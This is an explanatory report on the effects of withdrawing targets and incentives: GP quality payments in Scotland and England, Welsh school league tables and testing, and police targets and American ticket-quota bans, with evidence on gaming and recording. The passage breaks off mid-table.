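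When the payments began, care was already improving, thanks to new clinical guidelines and other programmes. An invented indicator might stand at 70% and have been rising by 4 points a year. Payment lifts it to 80% in the first year, 6 points above the projected 74%. The rise then slows, and the indicator reaches 83% in the third year, only 1 point above the projected 82%. It stays at 83% for several years until the payment ends, and then falls to 75%. Because the recent trend was flat, all 8 points count as a loss. The calculated effect is a gain of 1 point and a loss of 8, although performance is still 5 points higher than when the scheme began. Whether patients are worse off than they would have been without the scheme depends on whether the original rise would have continued for all those years. Nobody knows, though it couldn't have continued for ever. For 11 indicators the projected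 figure three years after payment began was over 100%, and Ho and colleagues left them out of the three-year results.

The two halves of the table also cover different indicators. There is no record of how many women with epilepsy received advice about pregnancy before practices were paid to give it, so that indicator could appear among the losses but not among the gains. Ho and colleagues therefore looked separately at 14 sets of indicators for which they had data on both gains and losses. The median gain was 1.4 points three years after payment began, and the median loss was 3.9 points three years after it ended. The results are scattered, so the fair conclusion is that ending payment roughly undid what it had achieved.

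The review is also not independent of the studies described above, because the 12 English indicators and the 16 Scottish ones make up most of the 31 withdrawn indicators behind its figures. It leaves out the eight that stayed level because it required three years of data both before and after the change. Including them would bring the median loss closer to zero.

Alcohol screening is a more plausible case of lasting damage. England paid practices separately to screen patients for problem drinking from 2008 to 2015. Morales and colleagues cite a study that found no improvement when this payment began and a rapid drop to below the 2008 level when it ended. This pattern fits the idea that payment can displace people's own reasons for doing the work. But this is a single programme, and screening is another activity that counts only if someone records it.

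### Recording and care

All these figures describe recorded quality, and some of the largest falls almost certainly have little to do with the care patients received. To earn the money for a mental health care plan, a practice only had to tick a box confirming that the plan existed, not show that it was good or even complete. Once the payment stopped, many staff presumably stopped ticking the box, and it is impossible to tell from the records how many also stopped making plans. Lifestyle advice can also go unrecorded, as when a doctor tells a patient with high blood pressure to lose weight but nobody enters a code for it.

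Changes in recording can also lower the score for blood pressure control, though this is less obvious because a reading seems objective. Suppose a practice has 100 patients with high blood pressure. Ninety have a recent reading in the coded part of their record, and 80 of those readings are within the limit, so the practice scores 80%. After the payment ends, the nurses measure everyone as before but type some readings into free-text notes, which the software does not count. Only 75 patients now have a coded reading. If the same proportion of these are within the limit, that is 67 patients, and the score falls 13 points to 67% although nobody's blood pressure has changed. In Scotland, the actual fall for patients with high blood pressure was 13.8 points.

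The scheme may also have made earlier care look better than it was. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that the readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than those taken at other times of the year, and were right at the payment limit. Part of the decline recorded in Scotland was probably not a real decline in care.

Two results for Scottish patients with diabetes give some idea of how much recording matters. The same scheme paid the same practices for controlling these patients' blood pressure and blood sugar, and both payments stopped on the same day. After three years, the estimated loss in blood pressure control was 10.4 points for one limit and 12.7 for a stricter one. The estimated loss in blood sugar control was between 2.1 and 5.0 points, depending on the limit, and the smallest of these losses could be due to chance. Results of laboratory tests that a practice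 requests go into the record automatically, but someone has to enter a blood pressure reading. If practices had simply stopped seeing these patients, both measures would have dropped by similar amounts. Much of the gap is therefore probably due to recording, though doctors may also have become less persistent about treating blood pressure.

Prescription records are just as reliable, because practices issue almost all prescriptions electronically. Morales and colleagues therefore gave most weight to the treatment and blood sugar figures. The use of clot-preventing drugs in heart disease hardly changed. They concluded that abolition probably had small negative effects on the care patients actually received.

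In England, thyroid testing and cholesterol control fell by roughly 10 percentage points or more, a worse result than in Scotland. Changes in recording habits can't explain these falls, because laboratory results enter patients' records automatically. Martin Roland, one of the investigators, took them to be real changes in practice, but was more cautious about the much larger falls in records of advice and seizures. The difference from Scotland may be due to how doctors use the tests. A diabetic's blood sugar result is likely to decide the next prescription, while a yearly thyroid test is much easier to put off for someone who has been well on the same dose for a decade.

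A real fall in testing also does not always mean a fall in quality. Andrew Green, who spoke for the British Medical Association's committee of family doctors, told Pulse that doctors had expected some of these falls because the scheme had paid for yearly work that did not need doing every year. That is a good explanation for the fall in thyroid tests but a poor one for the 37.5-point fall in blood sugar tests among people with serious mental illness. The fall in blood sugar tests is the strongest sign of harm in the English study, because the tests help detect diabetes and these patients live 15 to 20 years less than other people, largely due to preventable physical illness.

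Hospital admissions and deaths would be a better guide than practices' own records to whether care got worse when payments stopped, but the evidence on them comes from the start of the scheme. Ho and colleagues report a study of emergency admissions that good primary care can often prevent. Admissions for conditions in the scheme fell faster than other admissions, by nearly 3% in the first year and about 8% by the third, although other policies were also in place. Deaths from those conditions fell no faster than in a matched group of other countries. If paying for the indicators did not measurably reduce deaths, stopping is unlikely to have raised them by much, but the effect on admissions could have reversed. Morales and colleagues wanted researchers to look at prescriptions for blood pressure drugs and at admissions for heart attacks among people with high blood pressure. That would test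 the Scottish result much better than more blood pressure readings would.

The Scottish figures also don't measure the intended benefit of abolition, which was more time for patients. The scheme may have drawn effort away from other work. Ho and colleagues found that three years after it began, performance on 19 indicators that never earned money was a median of 1.9 points below trend, and 4.3 points below for the simple tasks among them. Patients also reported seeing the same doctor slightly less often. If abolition reversed these losses, the Scottish figures would not show it, because Scotland collected no comparable data on them.

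### The indicators England retired in 2025

England's most recent withdrawal, its largest for a decade, came in April 2025, when the NHS permanently retired 32 indicators worth 212 QOF points, or about £298 million. Primary Care IT's *Income Protected Indicators, Retired from 2025/26* lists 19 that paid practices for keeping a register of patients with a given condition, six clinical indicators, one public health indicator and six for quality improvement projects. The clinical indicators included a review of patients newly diagnosed with depression and the yearly physical health check for people with serious mental illness.

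This was only partly a withdrawal of incentive payments. Money worth 71 of the points went into the global sum, childhood vaccination fees and the cost of temporary doctors. The NHS moved the other 141 points to nine indicators for preventing heart disease and stroke. The blood pressure indicator described earlier rose from 14 points to 38, and its upper threshold rose from 77% to 85%. A practice at 77% can now gain from treating one more patient, which it couldn't before. If these nine indicators improve, it will be difficult to separate the effect of the bigger payment from that of the higher threshold.

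The date of the withdrawal is also misleading, because the incentive ended at least a year before the indicators did. Pulse explains that the 32 indicators had already been "income protected", which meant that practices received points based on their figures from earlier years and were almost certain to be paid whatever they did. All of the indicators had this protection by 2024–25, and some had it earlier. A comparison of 2024–25 with 2025–26 would probably show little change, since neither year had the incentive. NHS England also warns that the published figures for protected indicators may not reflect what practices did.

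NHS England published the first results under the smaller scheme on 27 August 2026. Of 6,145 practices, 75.8% earned over 90% of the points available to them, but this figure doesn't cover work that no longer earns points. NHS England collects data on that work separately, as *INLIQ (indicators no longer in QOF) v48* describes, and regulations require practices to allow the collection. It covers only the retired indicators that officials think worth following. An NHS England review found that very few people used the data.

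The scheme has already begun to grow again. Its maximum score fell from 635 points to 564 in 2025–26, going by the totals in NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2025/26* (2025), and rises to 582 in NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2026/27* (2026). The BMA's *Quality and outcomes framework (QOF)* (2026) lists a new indicator for diabetes and two for obesity among the additions. NHS England imposed these changes after the doctors' committee rejected the contract.

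The best early evidence on work covered by the retired indicators concerns the physical health check for people with serious mental illness, the same group whose blood sugar tests fell sharply after 2014. Every three months, NHS England publishes the share who have had the full check. It was 60.0% in *Physical Health Checks for People with Severe Mental Illness, Q1 2025/26* (NHS England, 2025), 58.0% in the next quarter and 65.2% in January to March 2026. The share has not collapsed, and its rise at the end of the financial year would be expected if practices try to finish their yearly reviews by March.

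Practices still had other reasons to do the checks. Health Innovation Network's *Evaluation of the physical health checks programme* (2025) describes a separate national target for at least 60% of patients with severe mental illness to have one by March 2025. The figures also lack a proper baseline. Payment last depended on the checks in 2023–24 at the latest, and the NHS changed how it collected the data immediately afterwards, according to NHS England's *Physical Health Checks for People with Severe Mental Illness*.

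## What happened to pupils when school league tables were abolished?

Unlike family doctors in Scotland, who lost money when the government abolished their indicators, Welsh secondary schools lost only publicity. From 1992 the government published every secondary school's exam results each November in England and Wales, and newspapers turned them into rankings, known as league tables. They usually ranked schools on one indicator, the share of pupils who gained at least five GCSEs at grades A* to C. GCSEs are the exams that pupils take at 16, and five good passes were the usual minimum for staying in academic study. The tables set no threshold, so they weren't a target in the full sense, but a low rank could reduce a school's funding, because funding followed pupils and parents could avoid a school that did badly.

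In July 2001 the new devolved government in Wales announced that it would stop publishing school league tables. Welsh ministers disliked what they saw as a consumerist approach to public services in England, and a government consultation found little support for the tables among teachers or the public. England kept publishing them. *A natural experiment in school accountability* (Burgess, Wilson and Worth, 2010) used this difference between the two countries to measure the effect of publishing the tables.

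Wales gave up the ready-made comparison of schools and the headlines that came with it, but kept much of the old system. Pupils followed the same curriculum and sat comparable exams, inspectors still visited each school at least every six years, and local authorities still collected results and used them to challenge weak schools. The figures for individual schools stayed on a government website. Burgess and colleagues looked at 17 secondary schools in Cardiff and found that 12 still advertised their latest headline result, while the five that did not had scored well below the local average.

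### How the comparison with England worked

Burgess and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, with English schools serving to estimate what would have happened in Wales if the tables had stayed. They grouped pupils by the year they took their GCSEs. The announcement came just after the 2001 exams, so they counted 2000 and 2001 as the period before the change and 2004 to 2008 as the period after it. They excluded 2002 and 2003 because those pupils had chosen their courses before the announcement.

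Next they paired 193 Welsh schools with 193 similar English ones. Welsh schools were poorer, less well funded and more rural than the English average, so the pairing took account of earlier results and trends, poverty, ethnic mix, spending, population density and the number of rival schools nearby. These are the raw averages for the paired schools:

| | 2000–2001 | 2004–2008 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
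| Five good passes, Wales | 49.8% | 54.6% | +4.8 |
| Five good passes, England | 46.4% | 54.7% | +8.3 |
| GCSE points per pupil, Wales | 38.6 | 42.2 | +3.6 |
| GCSE points per pupil, England | 38.7 | 44.5 | +5.8 |

Welsh results kept rising after the tables were abolished, and the loss is the extra improvement Welsh schools would have made if they had kept pace with England. The summary of the journal version (Burgess, Wilson and Worth, 2013) describes the damage as "relative to England", a phrase that does not appear in the summary of the earlier version.

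Finally, they adjusted for anything fixed about each school, for changes in its intake and spending, and for its pupils' results in national tests at 14, so the estimate reflects progress between 14 and 16. Welsh pupils scored 1.92 points lower than the comparison implied, and the share with five good passes was 3.4 percentage points lower.

One point is one grade in one subject, so each pupil lost about two grades in total, the same as getting a D instead of a B in one exam. Burgess and colleagues give the loss "per student per year", meaning that each year's pupils lost about two grades, not that the loss grew each year. In an average Welsh year group of 188, about six fewer pupils left with five good passes.

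The researchers call this a sizeable effect, comparable to raising class sizes from 30 to 38, based on optimistic estimates of what small classes achieve. The IFS, an economic research institute in London, described the same finding in 2024 as a small negative effect. Both descriptions are defensible because the loss was nearly a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread) across schools, but less than a tenth of one across pupils, whose scores vary much more.

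The result for points per pupil is more convincing than the result for five good passes, because the English and Welsh schools started almost exactly equal on points and then diverged. On five good passes, the English schools began 3.4 percentage points behind their Welsh partners and finished level, so some of their faster growth could be ordinary catching up.

### Which schools lost ground, and when

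The loss fell mainly on schools whose pupils were already behind. This table groups the paired schools by their pupils' test results at 14:

| Schools by pupils' results at 14 | Effect on GCSE points per pupil | Effect on five good passes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −3.2 | −7.3 |
| Second quarter | −1.9 | −4.2 |
| Third quarter | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| Highest quarter | −0.7 | −0.5 |

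Both figures in the bottom row could be due to chance. The pattern was the same when schools were grouped by poverty or by their position in the old tables. Schools at the top were usually full and well known locally, so the tables made little difference to them. Once the tables were abolished, schools at the bottom no longer faced being listed there in the newspaper each year.

Burgess and colleagues thought this embarrassment was probably the main way the tables had worked. If parents' choices had mattered most, the damage should have been greater where several schools competed for the same children, but it was about the same everywhere. Critics of the tables had expected abolition to mix poorer and richer pupils more evenly across schools, but in Wales they were no more evenly mixed afterwards.

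The timing is more awkward for the study. These are the estimated effects for each year's pupils:

| GCSE year | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCSE points per pupil | +0.1 | −2.1 | −3.9 | −2.6 | −2.0 |
| Five good passes (percentage points) | −0.6 | −3.1 | −6.3 | −5.0 | −3.7 |

Pupils who took their GCSEs in 2004 had spent the whole course without league tables, yet they showed no measurable loss. By contrast, recorded performance dropped within a year when English family doctors stopped receiving payments for an indicator. Schools may respond more slowly because teachers and heads for a while kept the habits they had formed under the tables, but something else may also have widened the gap from 2005.

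One possible explanation for the gap is a change in qualifications. Schools could enter pupils for vocational courses that counted as GCSEs, and England brought in new versions in 2005, two years before Wales. If the new versions earned points more generously, English scores would have pulled ahead for those two years. But Burgess and colleagues report that the courses supplied only 4.3% of a typical English pupil's points in 2006, and 9.5% among the weakest tenth. If the new versions were worth a quarter more than the old ones, a typical pupil would gain about 1% in total points, or less than half a point, while the estimated loss in Wales in 2006 was almost four points. The courses may have exaggerated the peak in the gap, but they are unlikely to have caused it, and the gap remained in 2008, after both countries had switched.

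A more cautious calculation by the same team averages the years before the change and the years after it separately, to avoid treating each year as independent evidence. The estimated losses are then 1.2 points per pupil and 2.4 percentage points, about two-thirds of the headline figures.

### Did Welsh schools simply stop gaming the tables?

A school that cares about its rank can concentrate on pupils who are one grade short of five good passes and neglect the others. If Welsh schools had only stopped doing this, the share of pupils with five good passes would have fallen while the average pupil learned as much as before. Burgess and colleagues tested this with average points, which the newspapers did not use in their rankings. Average points fell by 0.23 of a standard deviation across schools, almost as much as the published indicator, which fell by 0.24.

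A rough calculation supports them. In a group of 100 pupils, 3.4 lost their five good passes. If each had missed by a single grade, the group would have lost 3.4 grades in total, but the estimated loss was 192. Most of it must therefore have come from pupils nowhere near the borderline.

This doesn't rule out every kind of gaming, because a school could also enter pupils for more courses, or easier ones, which raises total points as well as the number of good passes. England's vocational courses of the 2000s have a poor reputation, and the IFS notes that they brought pupils weak benefits later in life. Some of the English gain may have come from entries like these, and those grades would have been worth little to Welsh pupils.

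### Other changes in England and Wales

Soon after the study appeared, Warwick Mansell, a journalist who had written a book against high-stakes testing, criticised it in *It is perilous to say league tables improve results* (Tes, 2010). He argued that English schools also faced data-driven inspections, pressure from central and local government, and performance pay, any of which could have raised results, and that the researchers should not have drawn conclusions about school quality from exam results alone.

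The first objection matters only if those pressures grew faster in England than in Wales after 2001, since the method removes any difference that stayed constant. Burgess and colleagues found no major divergence in how the two countries inspected schools, but they couldn't measure everything that ministers in London were doing. They also compared primary schools, where Wales had never published league tables. Welsh primary results gained on England's over the same period, which is evidence against a general decline in Welsh schooling. But the primary figures come from teachers' own assessments, and the researchers were reluctant to put much weight on them.

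Mansell's second point is fair, and the study acknowledges it. Nobody measured whether Welsh teachers taught more broadly or were happier without the publicity of league tables. *Abolishing school league tables in Wales* (Burgess, 2011) responds with results from PISA, the OECD's international tests of 15-year-olds. Schools can't easily drill pupils for these tests, and Welsh scores fell in reading, maths and science between 2006 and 2009, so Welsh pupils probably weren't gaining in general skills what they lost in grades. But Wales first took part in PISA in 2006, so there are no scores from before abolition to show whether the decline began in 2001.

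### Lost publicity or lost practice?

Wales ended most of its national tests as well as its league tables, so pupils may have done worse at 16 because they had less practice at sitting exams. In *Trends in examination performance*, slides from 2015, Harvey Goldstein listed this among three possible explanations, along with the loss of league tables and the Welsh exam board having begun to mark more harshly. Goldstein and George Leckie developed the analysis in an article the following year.

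Goldstein could test the third explanation because many schools in England also used the Welsh board. If it had become harsher, their pupils' grades should have suffered too. These are average GCSE English scores, on a scale where a C is worth 40 and each grade is 6 points:

| | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh schools using the Welsh board | 38.0 | 38.1 | 37.1 | 36.9 | 35.4 |
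| English schools using the Welsh board every year | 38.5 | 39.2 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 40.6 |
| All English schools | 38.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 | 40.2 | 40.7 |

Pupils in England who took the Welsh board's exam improved as quickly as everyone else in England, while the results of pupils in Wales got worse. Goldstein concluded that the decline was real. The last year's drop may overstate it, because the number of Welsh pupils in the figures fell by almost a quarter between 2010 and 2011, and the mix of pupils may have changed. But even up to 2010, the Welsh average fell by more than a point while the English average rose by 1.5.

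Testing and league tables ended further apart than Goldstein's slides suggest, so their effects are easier to separate. The slides date both to "around 2003". According to Tes, Wales abolished tests for seven-year-olds in 2002 and made those for 11-year-olds optional in 2005, but kept those for 14-year-olds compulsory that year. Pupils who took GCSEs between 2005 and 2007, when Burgess and colleagues found their largest losses, had therefore sat compulsory tests at both 11 and 14. Only the pupils who took GCSEs in 2008 reached 14 after the tests became optional. Even then many schools continued testing, as Tes reported that 70 to 75% of Welsh secondary schools had asked for external marking in 2006.

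Lost test practice fits the later decline much better. The pupils of 2010 and 2011 had no compulsory tests at 11 or 14, and their results fell, whereas earlier Welsh results had only risen more slowly than England's. The league tables had been gone for almost a decade by then, so their removal is a less plausible explanation for a new drop.

A boycott in England gives some idea of how missing a test affects pupils' later results. In May 2010 about 27% of the primary schools due to hold tests for 11-year-olds refused to do so. Regan-Stansfield (2017), in *The Impact of Standardised Testing on Later High Stakes Test Outcomes*, followed the pupils to their GCSEs, allowing for schools with weaker results being more likely to join the boycott. Pupils who missed the tests were 0.76% less likely to get five good passes. Their maths results fell by the equivalent of about one pupil in 20 dropping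 a grade.

That is less than a quarter of the Welsh effect, but the boycott removed much less than Wales did. The unions announced it less than a month before the tests, so most pupils had already spent the year preparing. Regan-Stansfield's estimate therefore includes the effects of missing the test and of having no result to guide the pupil's next school, but not the effect of losing the preparation. Welsh pupils eventually went without the preparation, the test and the result twice.

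Ending league tables probably held Welsh schools back in the mid-2000s, by between 2.4 and 3.4 percentage points on the headline indicator, although unmeasured changes in England may account for part of this. The end of the tables and the end of the tests could each explain the decline after 2008, and the data can't separate their effects.

### School comparison returns to Wales

The 2009 PISA scores reached Welsh ministers at about the same time as the league table study. Leighton Andrews, the education minister, spoke of "systemic failure" and announced in February 2011 that Wales would grade its schools and have each publish its performance in a common format. The University of Bristol's *Raising school attainment and informing parent choice* quotes David Reynolds, an adviser to the Welsh government, who called the study a "slap in the face with good data" and said it had helped prepare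 for the new system, which began placing schools in bands in 2012.

The IFS reports that Wales introduced a broader system for categorising schools in the mid-2010s but later abolished that too, and schools now evaluate themselves. From 2013 pupils aged 7 to 14 also sat national tests in reading and numeracy, though the government rarely published the results in a form that allowed comparison over time.

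If comparison had the effect that Burgess and colleagues estimated, restoring it should have helped, and most of all in poor areas. The PISA scores in Senedd Research's *How did Wales perform in PISA 2025?* (2026) offer only mild encouragement:

| Wales | 2006 | 2009 | 2012 | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 481 | 476 | 480 | 483 | 459 |
| Maths | 484 | 472 | 468 | 487 | 456 |
| Science | 505 | 496 | 491 | 488 | 476 |

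Maths improved by 19 points between 2012 and 2018, while reading barely changed and science fell slightly. Banding and the new tests began within about a year of each other, so even a clear recovery would not have shown which one had worked. Poorer pupils benefited little. The IFS estimates that at GCSE in 2019 they were 22 to 23 months of learning behind their classmates, a gap that had hardly changed since 2009. The gap in England was 18 months.

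Scores then fell steeply during the pandemic, by more than in most other countries. The IFS ruled out poverty, ethnic mix and spending as the main reasons Wales trails England, and thinks weaker external accountability and less use of data are part of the explanation. But Scotland and Northern Ireland also abolished league tables long ago, and in 2025 they outscored Wales by more than 20 points in reading, so other things must be holding Wales back as well.

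Welsh ministers also used to set themselves goals for PISA scores and rankings, but they dropped these, and by December 2023 their objective was simply continuous improvement in all three subjects. Maths and reading scores fell again in 2025. Dropping the goals is unlikely to have contributed much to the fall, because schools didn't prepare for the test and its results had no consequences for them.

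### Science tests in England and standards in New Zealand

Until 2009, every 11-year-old in an English state school was due to sit national tests in science, English and maths. After that, only a sample of pupils sat a science test, which still provided some evidence of performance, and teachers assessed everyone else. *Key stage 2 science sampling 2018* (2019), an official report, describes the sample in its final form. Officials picked about 9,500 pupils, five from each of 1,900 schools, and spread questions worth 330 marks over 15 booklets, of which each pupil answered three. This covered much more of the curriculum than one paper could. Because it gave no result for any school or child, nobody had a reason to teach to it.

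According to Schools Week's *Only 1 in 4 pupils meets expected standard in science tests*, the share of pupils reaching the expected standard fell from 28% in 2014 to 23% in 2016. In 2018 it was 21.2%. But the 2014 pupils had followed an older curriculum, and the fall from 2016 to 2018 is small enough to be due to chance. More of the selected pupils also missed the test in 2018, nearly 14% compared with about 10% in 2016, and the report counted them all as falling short. Among pupils who sat the test, the share reaching the standard barely changed, from about 24.9% in 2016 to 24.6% in 2018.

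Tes reported that in 2018 teachers judged 82% of 11-year-olds to have reached the expected standard in science, almost four times the share in the sample test. Some of the gap probably comes from pupils making little effort in a test that didn't count, and some from a demanding pass mark. Still, once the test for everyone was abolished, the only figure left for each school came from its own staff.

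Neither series shows whether science teaching got worse after 2009. The curriculum, the pass mark and the test design all changed later, so the later figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Ministers ended the sample tests after 2018.

There is even less evidence from New Zealand's National Standards. From 2010, teachers judged whether each pupil in the first eight years of school was above, at, below or well below the standard expected in reading, writing and maths. Schools reported the results to the government, which published them. A new Labour-led government scrapped the system in December 2017, which also ended the national figures.

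Even if schools had kept reporting, the results would have been hard to interpret, because teachers graded their own pupils and had reason to be generous while grades were public. International tests don't clearly show the effect of abolition either. The IFS cites an argument that scores had been falling in New Zealand, as in other countries with a curriculum built around general skills, and the pandemic began little more than two years after the standards ended. There is no sound basis for saying that abolition helped or harmed New Zealand's pupils.

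### School reporting in 2025–26

England still publishes results for every secondary school, but it has softened some of the judgements attached to them. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, stopped giving state schools single-word verdicts in 2024, and in November 2025 it introduced report cards that grade several aspects of a school separately. The government also could not calculate Progress 8, its measure of how far pupils advance between 11 and 16, for those who took GCSEs in 2025 and 2026, because no national tests were held when they were 11, during the pandemic. The league tables for these two years therefore reflect a school's intake more than its teaching.

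Welsh schools evaluate themselves, and inspectors publish reports without a summary grade. Pupils in years 2 to 9 still take reading and numeracy assessments, and the government now publishes national results every year. According to an opinion article in Nation.Cymru, neither schools nor ministers can use these assessments to compare similar schools, which was once normal practice in Wales.

The latest results in England and Wales have moved in opposite directions. *9 things we learned from 2026 key stage 4 data* (Kenney, 2026) reports slightly higher GCSE scores in England and the biggest narrowing of the gap between poorer pupils and their classmates since before the pandemic. *GCSE attainment gap widens for pupils from low-income families in Wales* (Mansfield, 2026) reports that the gap there widened from 78.6 to 82 points on the government's main measure, because results fell more sharply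 among pupils eligible for free school meals. The two countries use different measures, and one year of results proves little about accountability.

PISA scores England and Wales on the same scale. In 2025, England rose in the rankings for all three subjects and scored 36 to 40 points above Wales (Dyson, 2026, *PISA 2025*). The Welsh pupils who took the tests were the last not to study the country's new skills-based curriculum, so the curriculum can't explain their results. The new Welsh government has made raising school standards one of its six priorities and promised a literacy and numeracy plan for autumn 2026.

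## What happened when police targets and quotas were dropped?

The effects of abolishing a target are harder to identify in policing than in schools, because the police produce most of the figures on which governments judge them, whereas outside examiners mark pupils' exams. Officers decide whether to record an incident as a crime, which crime to record and whether the case counts as solved.

It also matters who set the target that was dropped. Ministers set national targets for every force and can abolish them. Chief constables and locally elected police and crime commissioners set targets for a single force, and these can remain for years after the national ones are abolished. A quota is a number that a supervisor requires of an individual officer, such as 20 tickets a month, and an officer who falls short may get a bad appraisal or a pay cut. Politicians often call all of these "targets".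 England and Wales abolished national targets in 2010, whereas the American laws and Dutch reforms of the same period dealt with quotas.

### Offences brought to justice

In the early 2000s British ministers wanted to close the "justice gap", the difference between the number of crimes that police recorded and the number for which anyone faced a penalty. Only about 5% of recorded crimes ended in a conviction. *An analysis of trends in first time entrants* (Sutherland, Disley and colleagues, 2017), a study for the Ministry of Justice, dates the resulting target to 2002. The target required the number of "offences brought to justice" to rise from 1.03 million in 2002/03 to 1.25 million in 2007/08, and the police met it a year early. *The game of chasing police targets* (Gibbs, 2020), a blog post for the campaign group Transform Justice, dates the Public Service Agreement containing the target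 to April 2004.

Each offence added one to the total, whether it was a stabbing or a stolen chocolate bar, and whether it ended in a charge, a caution, a cannabis warning or a penalty notice (a fine for minor disorder or theft). If an assault case takes 40 hours of police time and a shoplifting case takes two, an officer can add 20 shoplifting offences to the total in the time it takes to add one assault.

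Children were the easiest people to catch, since they tend to commit minor offences, often in public, and are bad at hiding them. Rod Morgan, a former chairman of the Youth Justice Board, told the New Law Journal that police had been "picking low-hanging fruit". The board had a target to reduce the number of children entering the justice system, and acknowledged in 2007 that this was in tension with the police target.

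A first-time entrant is a child aged 10 to 17 who receives a first reprimand, final warning, caution or conviction. The number of first-time entrants rose from 2003/04 to a peak of 110,784 in 2006/07, then fell by 81% to 20,544 in 2014/15. In April 2008 the government narrowed the police target to serious offences, which children commit less often, and in May 2010 it abolished the target.

The dates don't quite fit the idea that changing the target caused the fall. New entrants peaked at 28,697 in April to June 2007 and were falling by the end of that year, before ministers changed anything. Sutherland and colleagues suggest that some forces knew the change was coming and acted early. Morgan also thought that people in the system had recognised the harm the target was doing and were increasingly resisting it, so its influence may have weakened before ministers revised it.

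Youth crime, drug use and school exclusions may also have been falling, and the government had expanded its help for vulnerable families. But most of these changes began well before 2007 and were too gradual or too small to explain such a sharp drop. A more serious alternative explanation is the target ministers set in 2008 to cut the number of first-time entrants. They introduced it with "triage" schemes, in which police steered children who had committed minor offences away from the formal system. So within months of easing the pressure on police to criminalise children, ministers were pressing them to criminalise fewer.

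Whichever target mattered more, the fall seems to have come mainly from police decisions. Arrests of children rose and fell with the number of entrants, and the drop was much sharper for children than for adults aged 18 to 21. Forces' rates also became more alike. In 2004, Northumbria had the highest rate, at 305 entrants per 100,000 inhabitants, and Northamptonshire the lowest, at 71. By 2012 their rates were 53 and 59, respectively.

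The number of penalty notices issued to 16- and 17-year-olds fell along with the number of first-time entrants. This suggests that forces did not simply replace reprimands with notices. Doing so would have helped with both targets, because a notice counted towards the police target but did not make a child a first-time entrant. Police seem to have lost interest in dealing formally with minor offences once these no longer counted towards their target.

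The years after 2010 are the better test of abolition, because the target to cut first-time entrants was dropped too. The number kept falling anyway. CYP Now's *Number of first-time young offenders fell by a quarter in 2012* reports a 26% drop that year in reprimands and final warnings. The criminologist Tim Bateman, whom the article quotes, partly attributes the fall to the greater discretion that police had gained since 2008. By then forces had triage and informal settlements in place, and no target rewarded a return to reprimands. Police seem to have kept these routines after the target that encouraged them was gone.

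Much of the 81% fall reflected a change in how adults responded to youth crime rather than a change in the crime itself. But children still benefited, because tens of thousands fewer each year acquired a criminal record. Sutherland and colleagues also cite evidence that formal contact with the justice system can make children more likely to offend again. The remaining entrants were older and had committed more serious offences, and their reoffending rate rose from 2009, as expected once police were diverting minor cases.

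### June 2010 and the habits that survived

Theresa May, then Home Secretary, abolished the remaining national police targets soon after the 2010 election. *Police reform* (May, 2010), her statement to Parliament on 29 June, ended the target for raising public confidence in the police and scrapped the Policing Pledge, a set of promises to the public that included response times. In their place, May offered local crime data, regular meetings between police and residents, and an elected official in each area with the power to remove the chief constable. Under the degrees of withdrawal set out earlier, this removed the national threshold and the consequence attached to it but increased publication.

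Five years later May commissioned a review because officers were still complaining about targets. For *The use of targets in policing*, Curtis (2015) wrote to all 43 forces, visited 13 and ran an online survey that drew over 6,000 responses from officers and staff. Most forces had given up hard numerical targets, though some had done so only that year. Supervisors lower down often kept setting them. Some forces still used the number of arrests, stop-searches and intelligence reports as a basic measure of a front-line officer's work.

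Many forces had also kept targets for answering calls and reaching incidents because they wrongly believed these were still national requirements. Elsewhere the new commissioners had set their own targets. London's police had to cut both key neighbourhood crimes and costs by 20% and raise public confidence by 20%, and one commissioner wanted to cut violent crime by 40% in five years.

According to Curtis, a target shapes the meetings, reports and promotions around it, and these remain after the target is dropped. Managers who have only ever judged performance by comparing this month's figures with last month's will keep doing so. One chief inspector told the review that "as long as numbers go in the right direction I don't care". Another force reported the opposite problem, saying that clear goals had disappeared overnight and many staff were unsure what they were working towards.

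Survey respondents volunteered, and people with a grievance about targets were probably more likely to take part, so the survey can't be used to estimate how common the old habits were. Curtis was also a known opponent of targets and says so in the foreword. Forces that had dropped targets reported better decisions, happier staff and more honest crime records, but these are their own impressions. The review did not compare changes in crime, detections or response times between forces that dropped targets and forces that kept them. It also reports little evidence that targets improve performance anywhere in the public sector, which is hard to reconcile with the comparisons of hospital waits in England and Scotland.

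### Why police records are a poor guide

Changes in recorded crime or the detection rate after the 2010 abolition may not reflect changes in crime or police performance, because both figures depend on what officers write down. The detection rate is the share of recorded crimes for which the police have dealt with an offender. Suppose a force records 1,000 burglaries and detects 100 of them, a rate of 10%. If officers reclassify 200 of the unsolved burglaries as thefts, recorded burglary falls by 20% and the detection rate for burglary rises to 12.5%, even though the police have caught no more burglars.

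Curtis's summary of earlier research includes this kind of downgrading, along with failing to record crimes and encouraging offenders to admit to crimes they hadn't committed. In April 2014 the House of Commons Public Administration Select Committee published *Caught red-handed*, which warned against numerical targets based on police-recorded crime. That November, the police inspectorate's *Crime Recording: Making the Victim Count* estimated that forces were failing to record about one in five of the crimes that people reported, and about a third of violent ones. Ministers had abolished national targets more than four years earlier, so abolition alone had not made the records accurate.

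Forces then came under pressure to record crime properly. Over the next ten years recorded violence roughly tripled, while the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which asks people directly about crimes they have suffered, showed no such rise. The increase in recorded violence between 2010 and 2024 probably reflects police writing down violence they used to leave out, more victims coming forward and some new offences, rather than harm from abolishing police targets. The Home Office's *Police Performance Framework* now says that a rise in some recorded crimes is welcome when it comes from better recording or greater trust in the police.

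Even accurate records would not measure police performance very well, because so much else affects crime. The Home Office's *Police targets review published* quotes Curtis's comparison with the health service, whose quality can't be judged by the number of people who have heart disease.

### American bans on quotas

At least 22 American states ban or restrict police quotas. Critics say that quotas push officers into needless and sometimes unlawful stops, and that towns use them to raise money from fines. Supporters see them as a way to deal with idle officers. *The Effect of Police Quota Laws* (Edwards and Rushin, 2024) tested the bans using records of 32.6 million traffic stops by state highway patrols. Illinois, Michigan, Rhode Island and Tennessee had introduced or tightened limits on ticket quotas between 2010 and 2015, and six other states had no such limits.

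The study used three versions of difference-in-differences on monthly figures for each county, because the bans began at different times. The ranges below cover all three.

| Outcome | Typical level | Estimated effect of a ban |
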